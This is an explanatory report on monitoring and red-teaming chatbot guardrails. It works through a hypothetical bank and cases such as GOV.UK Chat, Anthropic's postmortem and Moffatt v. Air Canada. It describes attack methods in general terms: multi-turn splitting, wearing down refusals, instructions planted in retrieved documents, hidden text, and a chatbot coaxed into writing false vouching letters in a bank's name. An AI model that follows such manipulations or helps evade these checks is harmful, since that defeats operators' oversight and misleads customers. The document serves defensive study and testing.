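Reviewers can find misses more efficiently by starting with the messages that scored just below the filter's threshold. If 30 of the 50 misses were among the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages (an invented figure), reading 3,000 of those would turn up about 18. Some of the reading should stay random, because this method won't find a forbidden request whose wording was so unfamiliar to the filter that it scored close to zero.

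A language model can also read far more messages than people can. Suppose the bank gives a strong model 100,000 random unflagged messages, about five of them misses, and the model has the same error rates as the filter. It will flag roughly 500 legitimate messages and nearly all of the misses. Most of its flags will again be wrong because misses are so rare, but people will have to read about 505 messages instead of 100,000.

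Uber uses a model as a judge in this way. Pal and colleagues give it the conversation and the list of what the assistant may do, but withhold the filter's decision because seeing it might bias the judge towards agreement. People then review the cases where the judge and filter disagree. They also review a sample of the cases where the two agree, because two language models can easily make the same mistake.

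### Alarms

Reviews take days, so the bank also wants an alarm when something changes suddenly. AWS recommends an alarm for unusual spikes in denied responses, but it is hard to decide what counts as unusual.

With 5,945 flags a day, the bank expects about 248 an hour. If the flags arrive independently of one another, the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the mean. A common choice is to sound the alarm three standard deviations above the mean ("three sigma"):

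alarm level = 248 + 3 × √248 ≈ 295

Now an attacker starts a campaign that adds 30 flags an hour. The expected count rises to 278, but the alarm still doesn't go off in about six hours out of seven. The extra flags correspond to about 32 more forbidden messages an hour, a large increase on the usual 42. The bank doesn't notice because false flags normally make up 84% of the count, and their random variation hides the increase. Reducing false flags would improve both the alarm and the service. The alarm would still miss an attack that the filter can't recognise, because such an attack adds no flags.

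Counting flags over a longer period makes slow campaigns easier to detect. The extra flags grow in proportion to the number of hours, *h*, but random variation grows only with √*h*. The expected excess passes the alarm level when 30*h* > 3√(248*h*), which happens after about two and a half hours. The bank can run an hourly alarm for sudden attacks and a daily alarm for slow campaigns.

Real traffic also rises and falls with the time of day. Suppose the bank gets 10,000 messages an hour at night and 80,000 at midday. With the same block rate, that means about 59 flags an hour at night and 476 at midday. A fixed alarm at 295 would sound every midday, but at night it would miss an attack that added 200 flags. The usual remedy is to compare each hour with the same hour in previous weeks, which sets the alarm level at about 82 at night and 541 at midday. The campaign of 30 would then more likely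 than not be noticeable at night but almost certainly not at midday, so attackers who know this can choose to attack at midday.

Flags aren't independent either, because customers often reword a blocked question and trigger the filter again. If flags came in groups of four, the standard deviation would double and the alarm level in the first example would rise from 295 to 342. The bank should estimate the variation from its own history instead of the formula.

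Monitoring also needs an alarm for when the filter flags too little. If an update breaks the filter so that it passes everything, the block rate falls to zero, customers stop complaining about blocked questions, and every other measurement looks fine.

### Groups of messages and drift

The bank can use embeddings to group flagged messages by similarity and count each group, which can reveal a campaign that barely changes the total. If messages that mention instructions in payment references suddenly rise from the usual two an hour to thirty, the change is obvious without statistics. A pattern that red teamers have already found can have its own count and alarm from the start.

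Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, suggest further signals for fourteen kinds of threat. The operator can look for hidden text by counting invisible characters and watching for messages that break into unusually many tokens. It can look for a planted document by recording which documents the search retrieves and checking whether one keeps appearing in unrelated conversations or in answers that broke the rules. They also propose measuring how far a message's embedding lies from those of everyday questions. They argue for these signals but do not test them, and the last one would presumably flag many customers with unusual but legitimate problems.

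Drift is a slower change, in what customers ask or in how the chatbot answers. Banks already measure it for credit-scoring models with the population stability index. The bank sorts messages into categories and compares each category's earlier share *p* with its current share *q*:

index = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) × ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

If questions about cards fall from 40% to 30% of traffic, "other" rises from 10% to 20% and the remaining categories stay the same, the index is 0.029 + 0.069 = 0.098. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.1 are worth checking and values above 0.25 indicate a major shift. Here the new questions in "other" would be worth reading, because they may include some that the policy doesn't cover.

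AWS calls a shift like this data drift and distinguishes it from concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs. For example, if the bank abolishes its late fee, customers may ask the same questions in the same proportions, but last month's correct answer is now wrong. The index would stay at zero, so only checking the answers would reveal the problem.

### Scoring a whole conversation

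All the counts above treat messages as separate events, but a user can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, or wear down the model's refusals over many turns. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, try to detect this by updating a risk score after every turn. They compute three signals:

- Topic drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embedding of the conversation's original purpose and that of its current state.
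- Accumulated information tracks what the model has disclosed about each person, organisation or place. Sensitive details count for more, and the score grows faster as a profile nears completion.
- Falling resistance is the downward trend in refusals over the last few turns.

The simplest version of the detector scales the signals to a common range and adds them with weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. The better version, CRA-Net, is a small neural network with about 52,000 parameters that processes the signals turn by turn, along with details such as answer length and the score from any existing filter.

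In CoSafe, a public collection the researchers considered, every gradual attack has three user turns and all the other conversations have one, so a program can get a perfect score just by counting turns. They therefore generated 1,200 conversations of eight user turns each, half of them attacks and half harmless conversations on matching topics. A second set rewords the same plots. For a third test, they combined 750 of CoSafe's human-written attacks with 222 ordinary chats of the same length.

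The table shows the AUROC on each set, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect score. The researchers tested Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard on a larger version of the reworded set, with five types of attack instead of three.

| Detector | Generated | Generated, reworded | Human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of signals | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.063 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.919 |
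| CRA-Net with extra training | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.929 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole conversation | 1.000 | 1.000 | not tested |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B), whole conversation | not tested | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B), whole conversation | not tested | 0.992 | 0.997 |

The weighted sum did far worse than guessing on the human-written attacks, because ordinary chats change topic while an attacker stays on one. CRA-Net's near-perfect first result partly reflects memorised phrases, as the drop after rewording shows. Extra training that discourages the network from recognising the type of attack prevented this drop.

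CRA-Net ranked conversations well, with an AUROC of 0.919 on attacks by real people, but the bank also needs a threshold for flagging them. At the threshold Mishra and colleagues had set on generated data, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks and flagged 1.8% of the ordinary chats. A threshold low enough to catch 90% of the attacks would have flagged 16.2% of the ordinary chats. If the bank's million messages form 200,000 conversations, the two thresholds would produce about 3,600 and 32,400 false alarms a day.

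CRA-Net also did badly on two of the three types of attack when they were missing from its training data. When trained on two types and tested on the third, it scored 1.000 on wearing down refusals, 0.447 on split-up requests and 0.000 on gathering information about a person. The zero means it ranked every harmless conversation as more suspicious than every attack. The harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie and contained more names, which raised the signal for accumulated information.

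Some of the paper's evidence is questionable. The keyword-based refusal detector agreed with Llama Guard's labels only 11.5% of the time. For the version with extra training, the text reports no false alarms on 1,000 public chats under either of two calibrations, but the table lists a 60% false-alarm rate under one of them. The paper also reports that Qwen3Guard has an AUROC of 0.997 and that it flags every ordinary chat when it catches 90% of attacks. Both can't be true, because the second result would limit the AUROC to 0.9.

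Mishra and colleagues recommend CRA-Net where a model that processes the whole conversation would be too slow. The network runs in a fraction of a millisecond, but computing its signals took 73 milliseconds for each new turn in an eight-turn conversation and 1.7 seconds in one with 128 turns. Llama Guard 3 processed a whole eight-turn conversation in 84 milliseconds. For most operators, it seems better to start by running an existing classifier on the whole conversation, once they have tested it on their own traffic.

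An even simpler method is to count the flags in each conversation, along with scores just below the threshold. The bank can do this with the traces it already has. It should also keep a count for each customer, because the conversation count restarts when the customer opens a new chat.

### After the alarm

Suppose the bank releases policy version 15 at 2:00, with the new check for promises of money. By 2:20, three alarms have sounded: the output filter is flagging three times as many drafts as before, customers are rewording their questions, and the queue for human staff is growing.

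AIOps in Gartner's older sense is useful here. Event correlation combines the three alarms into one incident, because they began within minutes of each other and affect the same conversations. To find the cause, the software splits the flag rate by each field in the traces. The rate is the same in every region and on every device, but it is 0.6% under version 14 and 1.9% under version 15. The new policy is the likely cause, but the correlation still needs checking, since something else may have changed at two o'clock.

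Software can also act on the finding. AWS describes alerts that start an automated response, and versioned releases that let an operator restore an earlier version. The bank's system could restore version 14 within seconds, which would stop the false blocks but let the chatbot make false promises of refunds. Someone who knows how much each error harms the bank has to choose. A narrower measure, such as sending every question about fee waivers to an employee for the afternoon, may be better than either version.

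Automatic measures are safest when they are narrow, easy to reverse and agreed in advance. Turning off links in answers for an hour does little harm if the alarm was false. Loosening a filter because it flags too much is riskier, since an attacker could trigger the change by sending many borderline messages. Zhang, Wang and colleagues list tampering with telemetry among the ways to attack such systems. At Uber, signals from live traffic may start an investigation, but they never change an active policy by themselves. A separate program can draft a change but can't approve it, and a person reviews every policy before it takes effect.

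Software can list every customer who received a false promise, but a manager has to decide whether the bank will honour it.

### Three faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes how hard it can be to find a fault even with far more resources than a bank's. In August and early September 2025, three separate errors in the software around Claude made some of its answers worse:

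1. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic made it worse on August 29, and in the worst hour, two days later, the share reached 16%.
2. On August 25, a wrong setting on some servers began to give high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who had asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
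3. On the same day, a change to the code that selects the next token exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. The system then sometimes dropped the most probable token.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and it normally releases changes to a small group first. It says the evaluations missed the problems users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change.

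The first fault would have been hard to detect from averages. If a test had sent 500 questions through the live system in early August, about four would have reached the wrong servers. But the routing tended to return users to the same type of server, so a few people had a much worse experience than average. Splitting quality scores by server type, as in the bank's search for a cause, would have been more likely to reveal the fault.

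Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so they couldn't examine the faulty answers they needed. The company said it would develop more sensitive evaluations, run them continuously on the live system, and build better tools for investigating users' reports while preserving privacy.

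### Flags without intervention: Raine v. OpenAI

Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect a problem, whereas the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege that OpenAI's monitoring detected one and nobody acted. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the suit in a state court in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flagged messages per week allegedly rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than twenty by April. The parents claim that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted anyone who could have helped.

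If these figures are right, a count per user would have revealed the trend even though few of the messages scored above 90%. OpenAI would still have had to decide how to respond. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company reported 800 million weekly users that month, so this is about 1.2 million people a week, too many for a small team to contact. A service can instead change how the model responds, end a conversation, or reserve human review for cases that keep escalating.

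On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which concedes that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It also explains that human reviewers handled conversations about harming other people and could refer them to the police, but that the company didn't refer self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify parents when the system detects signs of acute distress in a teenager.

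In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms, which forbid minors from using it without a parent's consent and forbid anyone from bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than a hundred times to seek help, and that the complaint quoted the conversations selectively. At that time, no court had ruled on whether the alleged flags were accurate or whether they obliged the company to act.

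## Red teaming and turning its findings into filters

Monitoring finds a failure only after someone has caused it. A red team causes failures on purpose so the operator can fix them before a customer or an attacker finds them.

### How an exercise runs

Suppose the bank gives six testers two weeks with its chatbot. It first decides which version they attack, which accounts they use, and what counts as a failure. A policy such as "never disclose one customer's data to another" is too general to test, so someone turns it into goals that a tester either reaches or doesn't. With two fictitious customers, A and B, one goal might be to read B's balance while logged in as A. The bank also decides how much help to give the testers. If they can read the system prompt, they find faults sooner, but the bank learns less about how long an outsider would need to find them.

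Security specialists know how attackers get round filters, and complaints staff know what customers misunderstand. A member of the complaints staff might have asked the chatbot to waive a late fee on the first morning of red teaming.

In most attempts, a tester asks outright, disguises the wording, claims a false role, spreads a request over many turns, or plants instructions in a document that the chatbot will retrieve. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on threat monitoring, also list failures that need no clever wording, such as a cache that returns one user's data to another. Testers should ask plain questions too, since the chatbot made the false promise about the late fee without being attacked. They save every conversation, including the unsuccessful ones, because the bank needs them all to compute a success rate.

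Someone then has to decide which attempts succeeded. This can be unclear, for example when the chatbot withholds customer B's balance but confirms that B has an account. If two reviewers label the conversations separately, using criteria written beforehand, they will at least find out where they disagree.

Each success gets a severity rating based on how much harm the failure does, how many people it could affect, how easily it happens and whether the bank can undo the harm. 0DIN's *Guardrail Jailbreak*, a page from a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, rates jailbreaks "Low" in severity and defines them as attacks on the model alone, without access to other systems. The bank would probably give the same rating to a rude poem that took forty messages to extract. It should rate a false refund promise much higher, because thousands of customers could receive one in ordinary use.

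### Human and automated testing

Software can do much of the testers' work. One language model writes an attempt, the chatbot answers, and a second model judges the answer. The first model uses that verdict to write its next attempt. Six people who each hold 40 conversations a day will produce 2,400 in ten working days. Software can produce that many overnight and repeat them whenever the bank changes a prompt or a filter.

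Human testers are better than judge models at noticing failures that nobody had listed as a goal. For example, a judge model that checks only for leaked balances will mark a conversation as safe even if the chatbot promised a refund, whereas a human tester would probably report the promise.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't show that human or automated red teaming can replace the other. Paid testers found the few serious flaws in Anthropic's staged classifiers for which the company has published figures, but the outside experts who found universal jailbreaks for one version used automated tools. AISI's technique for generating universal jailbreaks is also automated, so automation isn't limited to easy attacks. Automation can still fail for mundane reasons. When Claude refused to write attacks for Uber's tests, the engineers used templates instead, which presumably vary less than a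 person's attempts would.

The bank could reasonably have people look for new kinds of failure and use software to look for more examples of each kind. Comparing the success rates of people and software is harder than it seems.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is

attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts

If 24 of the 2,400 attempts succeed, the rate is 1%. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

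1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

With *s* at 1%, that is 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and 99% after five hundred. The same 1% describes a small risk from a bored customer who tries once and near-certain failure against someone who runs a script all night. (Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who repeats a failed idea will mostly fail again, while someone who learns from each refusal gets better.)

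The rate also depends on what the testers count. Suppose two teams attack the same chatbot, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. One team counts every attempt separately and reports 2%. The other allows 50 attempts per goal, counts the goal as reached if any attempt works, and reports 64%. Both figures are correct, but a reader comparing them would think that the second team had attacked a much weaker chatbot or used much better attacks.

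Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons of attack success rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is more effective, because they are "apples-to-oranges" or rest on measurements with low validity.

A judge model's errors can distort the measured success rate of attacks. Suppose 24 of 2,400 attacks succeed, a rate of 1%. If the judge correctly marks all 24 but also marks 3% of the failures as successes, it adds 71 false successes and the reported rate rises to 4%. The better the chatbot's defences, the larger the share of reported successes that are judge errors, so people should read every conversation that the judge marks as a success.

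A useful red-teaming report gives the number of attempts per goal, the hours spent, the testers' skill and inside knowledge, the exact version tested and the judging criteria. The time testers need for a first success is often more informative than their success rate. AISI's testers eventually got past the safeguards of every system in their December 2025 report. A pass-or-fail result would have made these systems look alike, even though UKTN reports that the level of protection varied across companies.

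### Where one finding can go

One of the bank's testers asks the chatbot for a letter confirming to her landlord that she has enough savings for a year's rent. The chatbot writes it in the bank's name without checking any account. The output filter passes the letter because it contains no investment advice, other customers' data or promise of money. She repeats the request and gets such a letter in 6 of 20 tries.

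The bank can respond in six places:

| Place | What the bank adds | What that achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent test | The conversation and reworded versions of it, for every later release to pass | Engineers notice if the fault returns |
| Written rule | "The chatbot may not vouch for a customer to anyone else" | Staff know what to enforce |
| Filter | A check for drafts that vouch for a customer in the bank's name | The letters it recognises don't reach anyone |
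| Alarm | A count of requests for such letters | Staff notice if the trick spreads |
| Product | A button that creates a genuine confirmation from account records | Honest customers no longer need to ask |
| Provider | A report, if the flaw affects the model in general | The provider may retrain the model |

Every confirmed finding belongs in the permanent tests because adding it takes little work. But one run per release isn't enough. If a fix cuts the failure rate from 30% to 5%, a single run will pass 95% of the time, and engineers need about 60 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The written rule is necessary here because the policy didn't mention letters.

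To repair a failure, the bank should first check whether ordinary code can make it impossible. If testers had read customer B's balance, the best fix would be to let the software load only the logged-in user's records. No wording could then extract the balance, because the model would never receive it. This fix wouldn't prevent the letter, which the model can write without any records, so the bank needs a filter. A filter is a good choice when the fault is recognisable in the text and withholding the text does little harm. An alarm alone is enough only when single cases are fairly harmless, or as a stopgap until a repair is ready.

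The bank has to deal with the letter itself, since its model provider has no reason to forbid letters. A general jailbreak of the underlying model would be worth reporting to the provider, but the bank can't count on a quick fix. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of leading models with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for outputs related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit their findings to graders whose criteria are secret. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release, and has personal contacts at the companies. Even so, he finds that they dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables and never guarantee a fix.

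Two UK agencies want to make such reporting more regular. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explores how far methods for disclosing ordinary software flaws can work for AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, the agencies suggest principles for bounty and disclosure programmes, based partly on AISI's experience judging a public red-teaming contest. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* describes the agencies as broadly in favour of asking the public to look for bypasses.

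### Why a filter has to cover the paraphrase

The quickest way to close the finding is to block messages that contain both "letter" and "landlord". The filter then stops the tester's request, the chatbot passes the permanent test if the test uses her exact words, and the engineers mark the finding as fixed. But the chatbot still writes the note when the next customer asks for "a note my letting agent can rely on", and the filter blocks a legitimate query such as "My landlord never got your letter about my standing order".

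The filter and the test were copied from the same sentence, so the test could only confirm that the filter recognised that sentence. The component in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that scored perfectly only on its developers' own test had the same weakness.

A better method is to have someone who hasn't seen the filter write 40 rewordings of the request. Engineers use 20 to build the filter and keep the other 20 to test it. If the filter catches all of the first 20 but only nine of the second, it has mostly learned the wording of the examples. Engineers also need to test it on legitimate requests that look similar, because otherwise they may fix the misses by blocking every request that mentions a landlord.

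It also helps to check the answer instead of the question. Customers can ask for the letter in countless ways, but each successful attempt produces a text that vouches for someone in the bank's name, and these texts are far more alike than the requests. An attacker can ask for a disguised answer to get past the check, but a landlord couldn't use a letter written in code.

### GOV.UK Chat: from red team to output filter

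The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) has published an unusually full account of how red teaming led to a filter. In July 2023, GDS built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using the official guidance on the government's website, GOV.UK. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024) describes how colleagues from across government tried to break it before any real users tested it. A dozen users then tried the chatbot, and GDS later invited 1,000 people to a private pilot.

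Later red teaming exposed several problems that the team didn't believe it could solve by changing the prompt. On July 9, 2024, it decided to add a filter for finished answers. Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) sets out three options:

- The software could call a language model several times, once for each rule. That would be transparent and flexible, because each rule could have its own model, but it would be slower, cost more and use up the provider's limits on requests.
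- It could make one call, with all the rules in a single prompt. That would be faster and cheaper, but it would be harder to see what had gone wrong, and a complicated prompt might fail.
- GDS could fine-tune a model, which means training it further on synthetic questions and answers. The team expected accurate, tailored results, but this needed a large training set, retraining and extra running costs.

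GDS chose to check each answer with one call to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A single prompt had shown good accuracy in testing and used fewer tokens and less time than the alternatives. The pilot's deadline also influenced the choice. The team had done only preliminary work on fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and accepted that it would have no evidence-based comparison with that option. The choice was sensible under time pressure, but it doesn't show that one call is better than a trained filter.

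The team said it considered misses acceptable in a closed pilot but wanted to watch false blocks closely, because they would make the chatbot less useful. It decided to show users one general message when an answer failed, without naming the rule. This keeps attackers from learning what went wrong, though honest users don't find out either.

The filter's prompt contains numbered rules on matters such as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. According to Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the model returns `False | None` if the answer is acceptable. If the answer breaks the third and fourth rules, the model returns `True | "3, 4"`, and ordinary code converts the numbers into names. A separate check returns only a pass or a fail, depending on whether the user's question looks like a jailbreak.

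Returning numbers recovers some of the transparency that GDS gave up by using a single call. The team can count how often each rule is broken and notice if one rule suddenly accounts for most of the blocks. The numbers are also quick to generate. They don't explain the verdict, so an engineer who wants to know why an answer failed has to copy the prompt into a test tool and ask the model for its reasoning. The model may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with the original verdict.

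The Government Digital Service (GDS) has since ruled out fixes aimed at single questions. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the chatbot covers all published guidance, so every improvement has to work across all topics.

### Two pilots and a slow answer

The web pilot began in November 2024 with links on selected business pages, as Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) announced. Before the pilot, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) warned that users might jailbreak the system, as testers had already done internally. The team had strengthened its filters and planned to monitor the pilot closely.

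On the web, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. In a second pilot, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. By then the Government Digital Service (GDS) had replaced OpenAI's model with Anthropic's Claude. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that answers took an average of 10.7 seconds.

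Users found that wait acceptable but were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers. Streaming would reduce the wait and tested well with users, but GDS says it would have to redesign some of its filters first.

The reason is the output filter, which receives a finished answer and returns one verdict. With streaming, a user could read the first paragraph before the filter had received the last. GDS could check the answer in pieces, but four pieces would mean four calls to a model, each with the complete list of rules. A piece can also look harmless until the next one arrives. For example, "You don't have to declare this income" may be correct or illegal advice, depending on the condition in the following sentence.

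### Were all 508 attempts prevented?

GDS counted 508 attempts to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat during the two pilots and reports that its filters prevented all of them. If each attempt was a single question, that would be about one in every 52 questions. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government on March 9, 2026, made the same claim about the October 2025 pilot.

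The figure 508 is hard to interpret because the Government Digital Service post doesn't explain how the team counted attempts. GOV.UK Chat has a check that labels questions as jailbreak attempts and stops them. If the 508 are the questions this check stopped, the 100% success rate follows from the method of counting, because an attack that the check didn't recognise would be missing from both the attempts and the failures.

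The number of attempts the check missed depends on its detection rate, which GDS hasn't published. If the check recognises 95% of attempts, there were about 535 and it missed about 27. If it recognises 80%, there were about 635 and it missed about 127. The model or the output filter may have stopped most of the missed attempts, but the count of 508 doesn't include that information. The count may also include ordinary questions that the check wrongly flagged as attacks.

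Staff could have found attempted attacks in other ways. *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes an administration tool that highlights malicious use. People also read samples of the conversations, but the samples weren't chosen to find attackers. They include 2,135 questions from people who had filled in a survey and, in the app, the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope.

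The claim would be stronger if GDS had identified all 508 attempts independently of the filters and then found that none had worked. By the rule of three, the true success rate would then probably be below 3/508, or 0.6%, but only for similar attempts. Nobody has reported how long these users tried or how skilled they were, and most people who test a government chatbot on their phone probably give up after a few attempts.

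The specialist tests are better evidence, though no figures from them have been published. Testers from AISI and from a government IT health check both examined the defences against jailbreaks before the app pilot. According to DSIT, both found the chatbot resilient overall but said nobody can guarantee that every attempt will fail. AISI belongs to the same department as GDS, and the model's supplier, Anthropic, also helped with red teaming, so none of this testing was entirely external.

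GDS could settle much of the question by publishing its counting method and the share of known attacks that the check detects. Reviewing unflagged conversations would also help, although, as with any filter, there are limits to how well misses can be estimated.

### What has happened since March 2026

GDS made the chatbot available to users of the GOV.UK app on March 26, 2026, without publicity, to observe the safeguards in real use. By the official launch on May 14, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports the same performance as in the latest pilot and mentions further safety checks with AISI, but gives no new count of jailbreak attempts.

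In *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, Trendall (2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users by May 19, although each of them has to opt in to use the chatbot. Even a small share of them could outnumber the 10,777 people in the pilots, and they are also less likely to be volunteers who want the project to succeed.

The consumer organisation Which? tried the chatbot with common tax questions. Its article *Government launches AI chatbot* found that the chatbot turned away questions unrelated to government and blocked personal details such as phone numbers. But no filter of this kind would catch one of the chatbot's other answers. Asked whether people start paying income tax when they earn £12,570 a year, it said they don't. That is correct, because tax starts just above that amount, but Which? thought the answer could mislead someone trying to work out when deductions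 begin.

In August, the Government Digital Service (GDS) still called the chatbot experimental in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). GDS plans to stream answers by March 2027, according to its roadmap, *GOV.UK app*. The same release will let the model produce an answer in several steps. The filters will therefore have to change at the same time as the system they check, and much of the earlier red teaming will need repeating.

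### Between one exercise and the next

A red team tests one version for a limited time. If the bank holds two exercises a year and changes its model, prompt or filters every two weeks, human testers will test only two of that year's 26 versions. GOV.UK Chat has changed its provider since the exercise that led to its output filter, and its collection of guidance changes daily. Automated tests can cover every version, but they mostly check for failures that somebody has already found.

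Zhang and colleagues argue that operators should treat attacks and failures as a normal part of running the system. They start from the principle that all complex software has defects. Language models make this worse, they argue, because their output varies and engineers can't prove that they will behave correctly, as they can for some ordinary software. Companies already have teams that watch computers for signs of a break-in and respond when they find one. Zhang and colleagues want the same for chatbots, where the signs are harder to recognise because they depend on the context of the conversation.

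*US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported that government testers got four leading public chatbots to supply information for hypothetical attacks despite the chatbots' safety refusals. Other users can make the same requests, and those conversations will go unreported unless the operator's own monitoring finds them.

Monitoring can't replace red teaming, however. It acts after the event, which is too late if the chatbot has disclosed someone's balance, and, like the count of 508, it catches only what a detector recognises. GDS uses both, along with automated evaluation before each change. The bank's red team can also start its next exercise from the strangest conversations in the logs, and run it without telling the monitoring staff, to find out how many of its attacks they notice.

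## Who sets the rules and how changes are released

The bank's red team found that the chatbot would write letters vouching for a customer. Somebody has to decide whether the bank wants a rule against such letters and, if so, somebody has to add it to the live filter without blocking every customer who mentions a landlord.

### Where the rules come from

The bank's filters enforce rules from the provider, the bank itself and the law:

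| Source | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's usage policy | No loan decisions without review by a person | The provider |
| Bank's own policy | No promises of refunds | The compliance department |
| Law | No misleading customers about fees | Legislators and judges |

A provider's usage policy is part of the contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (September 2025) requires operators of consumer services that give investment advice or decide on loans to have a qualified professional review the output and to disclose that they used AI. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (October 2025) forbid automating high-stakes decisions about credit without human review. Neither policy deals with late fees, so that rule is up to the bank.

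An operator can be stricter than its provider but not more lenient. The bank can ban investment advice altogether, even where the provider would allow it under conditions. If the bank removed its own filter, the model's training and the provider's classifiers would still be in place, and the provider could close the account. Customers can adjust some hosted filters within limits. On Microsoft's Azure service, any customer can change how strict the filters are, but only those Microsoft has approved can switch them off completely. The bank can usually keep using a dated version of a model until the provider retires it.

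AWS recommends that an organisation's technical teams, business units, legal and compliance departments and senior executives all agree on what the guardrails should do. A group that large can't approve every small change to the policy. A December 2023 architecture guide from IBM divides the routine work among three roles. A governance team sets minimum criteria, a developer builds and tests a version, and a validator compares the results with the criteria and decides whether to approve it. IBM sells software for this, but the division makes sense without it, because the person who wrote a rule is badly placed to notice its faults.

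Uber has many assistants, so it also has to decide which rules they share. Pal and colleagues explain that each team edits the lists for its own assistant in a common registry. Once someone adds an attack to the company's central blocklist, every assistant blocks it. A badly worded entry there would also block legitimate requests to every assistant, so the central list presumably needs more testing than the lists each team edits.

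### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An operator can be liable for a chatbot's wrong answer even if nobody at the company wrote or approved it. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided such a case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024).

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight after his grandmother died. The chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Employees later told him the airline didn't allow this. According to barnoldlaw (2024), which reproduces passages of the decision, he claimed $880 as the difference between the two fares. Air Canada replied that he hadn't followed the proper procedure, that its contract terms protected it, and that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot.

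Rivers rejected that last argument, which, according to McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He found that the airline owed its customers a duty of care and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (quoted in Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. Interest and fees brought the total to about 812 Canadian dollars, according to Fox Business' *Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong info*.

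The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule, but this didn't help the airline. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) likewise stresses that the airline is responsible for everything on its site. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that a link to the fee schedule protects it from liability for a false promise about fees.

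The case is a weak precedent. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada. McMillan also points out that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI, and in November 2022 it may well have given prewritten replies. A language model's answers are harder to predict, which an operator might raise in its defence. But Moffatt relied on the chatbot because it was on the company's own website, and a customer would have the same reason to rely on a language model there.

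Moffatt could prove his case because he had kept a screenshot of the chat. If the customer with the late fee also has a screenshot, the bank will want its own record to compare with it. The standard in Moffatt's case was reasonable care, so evidence that the bank had tested its chatbot and corrected known faults could help its defence.

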